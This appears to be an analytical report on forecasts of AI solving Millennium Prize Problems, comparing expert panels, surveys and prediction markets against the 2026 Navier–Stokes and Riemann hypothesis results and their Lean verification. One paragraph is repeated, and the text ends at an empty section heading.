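The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

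People who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. As in the XPT, accuracy on short-term questions didn't identify whose long-term forecasts were right.

### Why a trend is easier to forecast than a discovery

Forecasting next year's test score is easier than forecasting a discovery, partly because errors have less time to grow. Suppose a score is rising by 10 to 20 points a year. Next year's score is then uncertain by 10 points, and a 60-point rise would take three to six years. If nobody knows whether the goal is 60 or 240 points away, the range widens to three to 24 years. Forecasters of a discovery don't know how far away the goal is, because the difficulty of an unsolved problem usually becomes clear only when somebody solves it.

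Benchmarks also average over many tasks, so an unexpected failure on one of several hundred problems hardly changes a model's score. A discovery depends on a single problem, and even the Olympiad medal depended on which six problems were chosen.

The type of question doesn't entirely explain the success of the 2025 forecasts. The 2021 benchmark forecasts also covered a single year, and they missed the MATH score by 38 points. Hardly anyone had tried to build a model for those problems, so the forecasters had no real trend to extend, and nearly all of the year's progress came from one paper. By 2025, several companies were competing on the same tests and publishing new scores every few months. The 2025 respondents were also a different group, and more optimistic about AI.

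The method has already run into trouble again. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores forecasts its writer made in mid-January. One extended a well-known trend in the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, and by early March it already looked clearly too low. Another forecast, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, was harder to judge. By the summer she had decided that it had failed too, but when she scored it she found the answer "a bit more ambiguous" than she had assumed.

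Forecasts of discoveries can also be too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a 50% forecast. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution a little over eight months after his deadline. His date was far closer than the ESPAI's 2050, but the score for a yes-or-no question doesn't reflect how close the date was.

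## Prediction platforms and markets

Anyone can enter a forecast on a prediction platform and revise it later, so platforms can reflect a new result within hours. AI Impacts, by contrast, published researchers' December 2024 forecasts in September 2026. But nobody chooses who answers on a platform, and some questions about open mathematical problems have attracted only a dozen people.

### How the platforms arrive at a number

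Metaculus users enter probabilities, or spread probability over dates, and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus bases its "community prediction" on the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Because old forecasts still count, the community prediction can lag behind forecasters' current views on questions that few people revisit.

Manifold is a play-money market, as The Information notes. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 0.10 on every share bought at 0.30, and buying pushes the price up. People therefore read the price as a probability. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) describes the same convention for real-money markets, where a contract that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a 60% chance.

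Manifold's software trades with users from a pool of shares and adjusts the price by a formula, so traders don't have to find a partner. In a simple version, the pool holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of "yes" is n/(y + n), and each trade must leave y × n unchanged. With 100 shares of each kind, the price is 50%. A buyer who spends 50 units adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out "yes" shares until the product is 10,000 again. That leaves about 67 "yes" and 150 "no" shares, and a price of 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would move the price only to 52%. One enthusiast can therefore move the price a lot on a small market.

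A survey usually counts every respondent equally, whereas a market gives more influence to people who stake more. That improves the forecast if confident people tend to be right. But traders are self-selected and may not know any mathematics.

### Whether AI would solve the next problem

In August 2020, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) opened the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which has attracted a fairly large number of forecasters for this subject. The median forecast barely changed between December 2024 (40%, 223 forecasters) and November 2025 (38%, 230 forecasters), although two AI companies announced Olympiad gold medals in that time.

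The question doesn't cover timing, but a related one does. In November 2025 its 61 forecasters gave a 25% chance that anyone would produce the next solution by October 2028, and a 50% chance by September 2031. If the answers to the two questions are independent, the chance of an AI solution was about 10% by October 2028 (38% of 25%) and 19% by September 2031. LEAP's median expert had just given 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by 2030, so the Metaculus crowd didn't expect an AI solution any sooner than the panel did.

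A third Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, had a very different answer. The median forecast from 182 people was 58%, and the question had closed to new forecasts by January 2025. In November 2024, the median forecast on the "when" question was October 2031, which implies less than a 50% chance before 2028. Both questions are on the same site and concern practically the same event, so the disagreement must come from who answered, when they answered, or details of the wording. The 58% forecast now looks excellent, but a reader in 2025 had no obvious reason to prefer it.

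OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution should settle all three questions if mathematicians accept it. MathWorld reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently" settled on 11 September 2026 but still labels it "Active". It is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved any of the questions. If Metaculus credits the solution to AI, the Brier score is 0.38 for the 38% forecast and 0.18 for the 58% forecast.

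Metaculus also had a pair of questions about Navier–Stokes itself. In autumn 2025, 14 people on Metaculus' *When will the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness conjecture be proved true?* (2021) had a median later than 2121. For a proof that the conjecture is false, 12 people had a median of 2081. OpenAI's result is of the second kind and came 55 years before that median. The 2081 date partly reflects how likely forecasters thought the conjecture was to be false, as well as when they expected the problem to be settled. Anyone who thought the conjecture was probably true had to put most of their probability on "never" in the second question, even if they expected somebody to settle the problem soon.

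### The question that may still be open in 2035

The Metaculus question with the strictest wording requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal.

| Copy from | Forecasters | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | October 2039 | – |
| January 2025 | 14 | December 2033 | 39% |
| July 2025 | 16 | July 2036 | 28% |
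| Summer 2025 | 17 | December 2035 | 27% |
| August 2025 | 18 | August 2035 | 27% |
| November 2025 | 20 | June 2035 | At least 25% |

Between January and July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus moved two and a half years further into the future, although AI systems were improving quickly. Two more people joined the forecast in that period. With so few forecasters, one newcomer or one changed mind can shift the date by a year or more, so the movements in this table are weak evidence about AI.

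OpenAI's announcement was surely the kind of event most of these forecasters had in mind, but it may not meet either condition. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof "produced by an internal OpenAI system". *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) adds that the company's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Choosing which ideas to pass on takes mathematical judgement, even though passing them on adds no new mathematics. Whoever resolves the question will have to decide whether that counts as help.

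OpenAI also released its proof as a paper and Lean code on its own site, not in a journal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is further from qualifying. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge worked with Claude and released Lean code without a conventional paper.

The strict question can therefore stay open for years. If a qualifying paper appears in 2035, the 2025 median will look exactly right, even though many forecasters were presumably thinking about what AI could do rather than how journals handle authorship.

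Manifold has similar questions, but they date a solution by when the proof becomes public. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025, with 173 traders. It requires a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay Institute has accepted, and people may not add any mathematical insight, but only the proof itself has to be public by the deadline. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had a central date of March 2034, and even a preprint sets the year. If a journal publishes OpenAI's paper in 2028 and everyone agrees that the AI worked alone, Manifold will date the solution to 2026 and Metaculus will date it to 2028.

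A market with a later deadline, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*, was at 50% in February 2026. One trader there argued that the price should be 5% at most, because people working with AI would find a solution before AI did alone. If the European Mathematical Society's description is right, that trader correctly predicted how the first solution would be found, and traders who expected AI to succeed may still lose.

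The real-money exchange Kalshi has the strictest condition, an official announcement that the Clay Institute has awarded a prize. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives the rules, which exclude "a counterexample or disproof" unless a market specifically allows one. OpenAI showed that smooth fluid motion can break down. The Clay Institute accepts an answer in either direction for this problem, but a trader could argue that Kalshi's rules exclude OpenAI's result.

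In June 2026 the price implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so an award by then required a paper published by the end of 2025. No accepted solution existed, so the price was too high regardless of how good AI was about to become. Trading was also thin. Octagon AI (2026) counted 5,537 contracts in total, worth at most $5,537, and recorded that the implied chance of an award before 2028 fell from 40% to 16% in one day in February. In the same snapshot, a "yes" contract for 2035 cost 57 cents and a "no" contract 49 cents. Because these prices add up to more than a dollar, they only narrow the probability to between 51% and 57%.

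### Short deadlines

*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, set a deadline of July 2025. By November 2024, 73 people had made forecasts. Their median was 1%, but a few much higher forecasts raised the mean to 2.8%. By January 2025, the median on Metaculus was 0.8%.

A similar Manifold market, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, stood at 8% at around the same time, with 40 traders, and resolved "no" on 1 July 2025. The Metaculus forecast was better, though Manifold's error may reflect weak incentives more than optimism. A trader sure of "no" could buy it at 92 and receive 100 half a year later, a 9% gain in play money, and might have found better bets.

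These forecasts were right, and OpenAI announced its solution 14 months after the deadline. A correct forecast of a 1% chance in one half-year doesn't show that the forecasters understood what would happen in the next two.

Traders in another market became more optimistic, although the price barely changed. On Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, the price was 24% in April 2025 and 27% in May 2026, when there were 13 fewer months left for a solution. The market closes at the end of 2027. If the chance is the same every month, the price implied about 0.9% a month at first and 1.7% a month by May 2026. The title gives the deadline as the end of 2028, so some traders may have had that year in mind, which would make the increase smaller. Even at the higher rate, the chance of a solution between May and early September was only about 6%.

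### The Riemann hypothesis "at 2035"

After Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him alongside a Metaculus chart from just before the announcement, which supports the claim, and adds that the projection had been in the 2040s as recently as July. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on a related Metaculus question had predicted a solution in December 2059.

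Together, the two sources suggest that the expected date moved by more than twenty years in twelve months, though the chart may show a different question.

Mowshowitz assumes that active forecasters expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, though still well after 2026, because many users never return to update their forecasts. If the chance of a proof were the same every year, a median of 2035 would mean about 8% a year, or roughly 1% for the last six weeks of 2026.

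The crowd still did better than Terence Tao, whose forecast was "maybe 2050", and better than Claude. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later wrote that its largest error was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

Manifold's markets on the Riemann hypothesis were tiny. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* let traders bet on a proof by people, by AI, by both together, or no proof. Two copies of the page from roughly a year before the proof show 16 and 20 traders. A proof by both together, which is what happened, stood at 20% in one copy and 8% in the other, though the total amount traded differed by only 81 units of play money. The market also requires publication in a prestigious journal, so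 "no proof" could still win.

The price on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was 5% in December 2025. Anthropic's mathematician found a proof first, so the answer should be "no" and the 5% will score very well, though the market's traders may have been as surprised by the proof as everyone else. On Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?*, ten traders gave Navier–Stokes a 17% chance of being among the last three and the Riemann hypothesis a 58% chance. Navier–Stokes was solved first and the Riemann hypothesis second, and four other problems were still open in December 2026, so neither can be among the last three.

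After the proof, the real-money price for somebody settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Traders also put the chance of a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026 at 16%. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction, but only the outcome can show how much of the jump was justified.

### Did frequent updating give earlier warning?

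Platforms gave somewhat more warning than the surveys. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance of an AI solution by 2030, compared with 27% on Metaculus and 31% on Manifold, even though both platforms required the AI to work alone and LEAP didn't. The ESPAI's date for an independent AI solution was 2050, about 15 years later than the Metaculus median.

Updating doesn't explain much of that lead. The strict Metaculus question already had a median of 2033 in January 2025, and the forecast chance of success before 2030 fell after that. A more likely explanation is that people who seek out a question about AI and Millennium problems are more optimistic about AI than people who receive a survey by email.

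The Riemann forecasts are better evidence for updating, since they moved a long way in the right direction during 2026. No survey tracked opinion closely enough to show such a shift. But someone who checked the forecasts every week would still have expected to wait about nine years.

The direction in which the forecast moved may have been more informative than the date itself. Forecasters who use everything they know should be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests they are reacting too slowly. Three readings over a year are too few to establish this, and stale forecasts would produce the same pattern.

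People inside the companies were best placed to give a warning. Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November 2026, so colleagues who followed the work could have known weeks before the public that a proof was possible. Kalshi's rules for its prize contract bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, which protects other traders but also keeps the best-informed forecasts out of the price.

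## What AI had done in mathematics by December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic released proofs that settle two Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's median expert had given a 10% chance that even one would be settled by the end of 2027. OpenAI also released hundreds of smaller results and announced a large result that the public can't yet check. These results aren't equally good tests of the forecasts, because AI did more of the work in some than in others, and some have passed much stricter checks.

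### Navier–Stokes with an external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity, which damps the motion, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. Statements A and B are that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force, stays smooth forever. Statements C and D are that the motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

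It is easy to make a fluid blow up if any force is allowed. One can choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite and define f as whatever force balances the equation. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

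OpenAI had been training the model for a few days when, on 1 September, its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set the model to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, while others tried to find flows that break down. About 100 agents solved one of the easier questions in roughly 50 hours by finding a blowup in the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) that needed no outside force. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler result. The staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass ideas between the groups.

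The agents finished on 5 September, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is more than the prize is worth.

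Mathematicians have had trouble learning anything from the 166-page paper. In the Bulgarian news report *AI реши задача на 90 години*, James Maynard of Oxford said it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who led the rival attempt with Google DeepMind, said the paper wasn't written for people and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

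### OpenAI's October releases

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Reading one a day would take a mathematician almost two years, so the count is a better measure of how fast the model works than of how much mathematics people have gained.

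Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three larger claims that followed on 26 October. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is that a shape containing needles pointing in every direction must have the same dimension as the space around it, even if the shape has zero volume. Mathematicians had previously proved this only up to three dimensions.

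Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the task of deciding whether a list of logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. The hypothesis is that, in the hardest cases, the time any algorithm needs grows exponentially with n. Computer scientists had long assumed this. A disproof doesn't settle P versus NP, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time, the standard for P. OpenAI released the model's output on both problems, so experts could start checking it.

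OpenAI's third claim concerns the Yang–Mills problem, which asks mathematicians to show that the theory behind particle physics exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", a smallest possible mass above zero. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, decides what to do with it. Even a correct proof of existence would leave the mass gap open. For now the claim is only a company's announcement, so it gives forecasters little evidence.

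### The Riemann hypothesis

For numbers s above 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers in a standard way. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a smooth estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, while Gauss's estimate gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the estimate's error for primes up to x grows only slightly faster than √x.

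Levent Alpöge's timeline of the proof, which thezvi summarises, begins with one of the results OpenAI released on 6 October. He recognised that it was related to Stepanov's argument for the easier analogue, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument relies on functions that vanish several times over at the same point. Detecting this requires derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge chose a setting where he thought a substitute for differentiation might exist. Claude then worked out how to get the same effect by chaining many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and proposed how long the chain should be.

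Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found the proof late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. On 20 November he released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

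The next day's certificate, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), rests on four checks:

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar, easier one. Two independent tools compared the two.
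4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. This check is needed because anyone can "prove" the hypothesis in Lean by adding it as an axiom. The proof could now be wrong only if several separately written programs shared a fault. Maynard told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

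Mathematicians have argued more about whether Alpöge should have released a proof he didn't fully understand. Brian Conrad of Stanford called the release "frankly completely outrageous", while Frank Calegari of Chicago defended Alpöge, according to Hindustan Times. Calegari borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf. Alpöge says the code is "full of garbage", and he seems to be right, since one team has cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length.

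A human proof may also be coming. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a manuscript of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is incomplete and has gaps.

### Navier–Stokes without a force

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper, also written with the help of AI, in which they claim that a fluid can blow up even when no force acts on it. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, which leaves open whether fluids always stay smooth without such a force. Most experts took the problem to be about that question, and the new paper would show that the answer is no.

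But nobody can fully check it yet. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that one key step depends on a file of numerical data that the two mathematicians hadn't released by late November. They promise in their paper to release it. The claim is more credible than the Yang–Mills one, because experts can read nearly all of the argument, but it shouldn't count in anyone's favour yet.

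### What a Lean check doesn't establish

A Lean check covers only the formal statement and its proof, and not anything the authors write in English alongside the code.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how an incorrect proof can come with a correct Lean check. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the code, so a careless reader might conclude that the original argument was sound.

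They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function that solves a certain equation in terms of the function F on the equation's other side. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and N⁻¹F for the solution. The paper claims

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest Lean theorem has m + 5 in place of m + 4. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative, and it adds up a different infinite series to get there. For another estimate, on the effect of pressure, the code contains both a different bound and a substantially different argument.

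The extra derivative probably doesn't matter for the final theorem, since F has derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the code contains a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the code verifies one, and people still have to check the one in the paper by reading it.

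Faithful translation is also difficult in general, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities correctly. They rank this task as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), the standard example of a problem computers can't solve. Their theorem covers the worst case, and mathematicians who know the subject can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the study shows.

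The Riemann proof has no such mismatch between code and paper because nobody has written a paper yet. The problem will arise when someone does.

The mismatch does not affect most forecasts, because one valid proof is enough to show that AI can prove a theorem. It would matter for a forecasting question that requires AI to write a correct paper.

### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes

The rumour that reached OpenAI on 1 September was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had been using AI to find a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force, and had kept drafts in Codex. They released the result the night before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method to solve the full problem.

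OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied this, saying that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. The Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and published that method, so both teams could have got it from their work.

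OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It conceded in its announcement that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, might have helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It has also made the stronger claim, citing an internal investigation, that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". Outsiders can't test either statement without access to the training data.

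Even if no mathematics leaked, the rumour gave OpenAI useful information, because a company that believes somebody has just solved a Millennium problem has a good reason to spend millions of dollars on one. OpenAI says it then offered the pair a joint announcement because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It has recognised that they were the first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

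On 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists signed a statement criticising the mismatch between AI companies' aims and those of mathematicians. In response, OpenAI created an independent advisory group to help review and publish results, but the group has no say in how fast the company pursues new ones.

The dispute has little effect on the forecasts. If Buckmaster is right about everything, OpenAI's agents started from an approach that two people had chosen with AI's help, but the agents still did most of the proof. That would weaken the claim that AI proved the theorem alone, but nobody involved disputes that AI helped substantially.

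### The Clay Institute's position

In September the Clay Institute wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, the day after the Lean certificate. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* later reported that the institute had moved the hypothesis to a list of "active" problems, but the article is a garbled summary that credits the proof to the wrong mathematician, so the move needs confirmation.

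The Clay Mathematics Institute gave its fullest response in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December. The update calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and refers to the proof as found and formally verified, but it announces no award and no change to the rules. It says the principles behind the rules remain valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Lean can establish correctness within a day, but the institute expects human understanding to be arduous to reach and gives no date for it.

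It describes the two problems slightly differently, still referring to "claims" that somebody has settled Navier–Stokes. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, likewise says that OpenAI's solution has not been verified with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

### Which results count

LEAP's question resolves "yes" only after a credible report from the Clay Institute. The table compares this strict reading with a loose one that requires only a checked proof with essential help from AI. The table also includes the ESPAI milestone, which requires a machine to solve a long-standing problem "without more input from humans".

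| Result | LEAP, strict | LEAP, loose | ESPAI's long-standing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Not yet | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI's staff added no mathematics |
| The 722 manuscripts | No; none solves a Millennium problem | No | Depends on the manuscript |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis | No; neither is a Millennium problem | No | Yes, if the proofs hold and people added no mathematics |
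| Yang–Mills existence | No | No | No, until someone can check it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not yet | Yes | No; Alpöge chose the approach |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | No | Not until the missing file appears | No; two mathematicians worked on it |

The Kakeya and Exponential Time results strengthen the case that AI has met the ESPAI milestone. If either result is correct and the model produced it without mathematical help, whether AI has met the milestone no longer depends on how one judges the Navier–Stokes dispute.

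The institute's December statement refers to AI only in general terms and doesn't mention Claude. A strict reader might say that the institute has already reported a solution of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Forecasting Research Institute could reasonably wait for something clearer.

The Riemann proof should pass LEAP's test of substantial help, since Alpöge has testified that much of the argument was beyond him. If Masullo completed his manuscript, it would show that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI. That wouldn't change the result of the test, because the criteria concern whether people could have produced Claude's part of this proof, and Masullo's argument is different.

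### Brier scores for the panel

None of LEAP's deadlines has passed, so these scores are provisional. The bottom and top quartiles are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| By the end of 2030, bottom quartile | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| By the end of 2030, median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
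| By the end of 2030, top quartile | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| By the end of 2040, bottom quartile | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| By the end of 2040, median | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| By the end of 2040, top quartile | 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 |

On the loose reading, the event has happened, so the "yes" column applies to all three dates. On that reading, the median expert did much worse than a coin toss for 2027 and 2030, and the optimists scored best at both dates for which the table gives quartiles. The platforms did only a little better than the panel. If we ignore the platforms' requirement that the AI work alone, Metaculus' 27% for a solution before 2030 would score 0.53 and Manifold's 31% would score 0.48.

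On the strict reading, the result depends on when the Clay Institute chooses to report something. If it says nothing definite before 2028, the median forecast of 10% for 2027 scores an excellent 0.01, although AI had solved the problem with more than a year to spare. For 2030, suppose r is the chance that the institute reports in time. The median expert's expected score is

0.64r + 0.04(1 − r) = 0.04 + 0.6r,

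which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50% only if r is below 35%. The chance is probably well above that, since the institute has four years and has already written about both proofs, but nobody knows how long it will wait for human understanding of such a long argument.

The chance is probably well above that, since the institute has four years and has already written about both proofs. But nobody knows how long it will wait for people to understand such a long argument.

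The timing was more surprising than the 2027 score suggests. If the median expert thought a solution equally likely in every month, a 10% chance by the end of 2027 implies a chance of only 4% to 5% in the first year after the survey, which is about how long OpenAI took. On the same assumption, the chance of two solutions within fifteen months was about 1 in 650 if they were unrelated. They plainly weren't, because a rumour about Alpöge's work started OpenAI's effort, and one of OpenAI's October results then led Alpöge to start his proof.

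Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts after the first solution. Understanding AI reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked some of them how likely anyone was to solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and they said 10%. If the institute accepts the Lean certificate for the Riemann proof as a solution, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

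### How the low forecasters' reasons fared

Many of the LEAP forecasters who gave low probabilities relied on the historical rate, as mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That was a sensible starting point in 2025, but events have since shown that the rate doesn't hold in the AI era. At that rate, the chance of two or more solutions in any given 73-day period, the gap between OpenAI's announcement and Alpöge's, is about 1 in 30,000. Choosing the period after the fact exaggerates how unlikely the solutions were, but no reasonable correction would make the old rate plausible.

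The mathematician who contrasted Olympiad problems with Millennium problems was right that they differ, but underestimated how well success on the first predicted success on the second. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes less than fourteen months after AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard. Low scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier were an even poorer reason for doubt, since they lasted only about a year.

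One specialist had predicted that AI would get new results only with known techniques, and only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The prediction about easy results is wrong, but the one about known techniques has held up better than one might expect. OpenAI's agents built on the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Riemann proof derives from Stepanov's. Most human proofs also build on earlier ones, however, so this doesn't distinguish AI from human mathematicians very well.

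Mathematicians don't yet know whether the problems needed new concepts. Alpöge's account suggests that Claude supplied at least one important new idea, the long chain of theta lifts, and he expects others to simplify the argument greatly. Until somebody explains the argument properly, mathematicians can't tell whether it contains a new theory or a very large number of ingenious steps with familiar tools. A forecaster who said that a solution would require new concepts may have been right, and wrong only in assuming that AI couldn't find them.

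The belief that language models would need explicit logical rules built in has fared badly. OpenAI's agents had finished their Navier–Stokes proof before Astra translated it into Lean, and Alpöge describes finding the argument with Claude and then formalising it in Lean. But OpenAI hasn't described the model's design in any detail, so its architecture could have changed in an important way.

Similarly, the panelist who doubted that reinforcement learning could take a model beyond human experts may have been wrong. Both companies use the technique, but neither has explained how much it contributed to these proofs. The broader conclusion, that AI would stay below the level of the best mathematicians, is much harder to defend now. OpenAI's agents did in 88 hours what mathematicians had failed to do in decades of trying, though the agents could draw on that earlier work.

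The remaining objection concerned only the prize procedure, and it has held up well. Forecasters who gave low probabilities expected the Clay Institute to be slow, and the institute has since described its process as unhurried and defended the delay. A panelist who gave 2% for 2027 purely because of the waiting period may end up with one of the best scores on the panel. That score would reflect a correct judgement about the institute, but it wouldn't show whether the panelist had expected AI to solve anything.

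## What AI had done in other sciences and in AI research

Most forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, but it is harder to tell whether they did so in other fields. A computer can check a proof in a day, while a new drug needs years of trials, and no program can reliably judge whether research was worth doing. Much of the evidence on AI research also comes from the companies that sell the systems.

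### Protein shapes and a Nobel Prize

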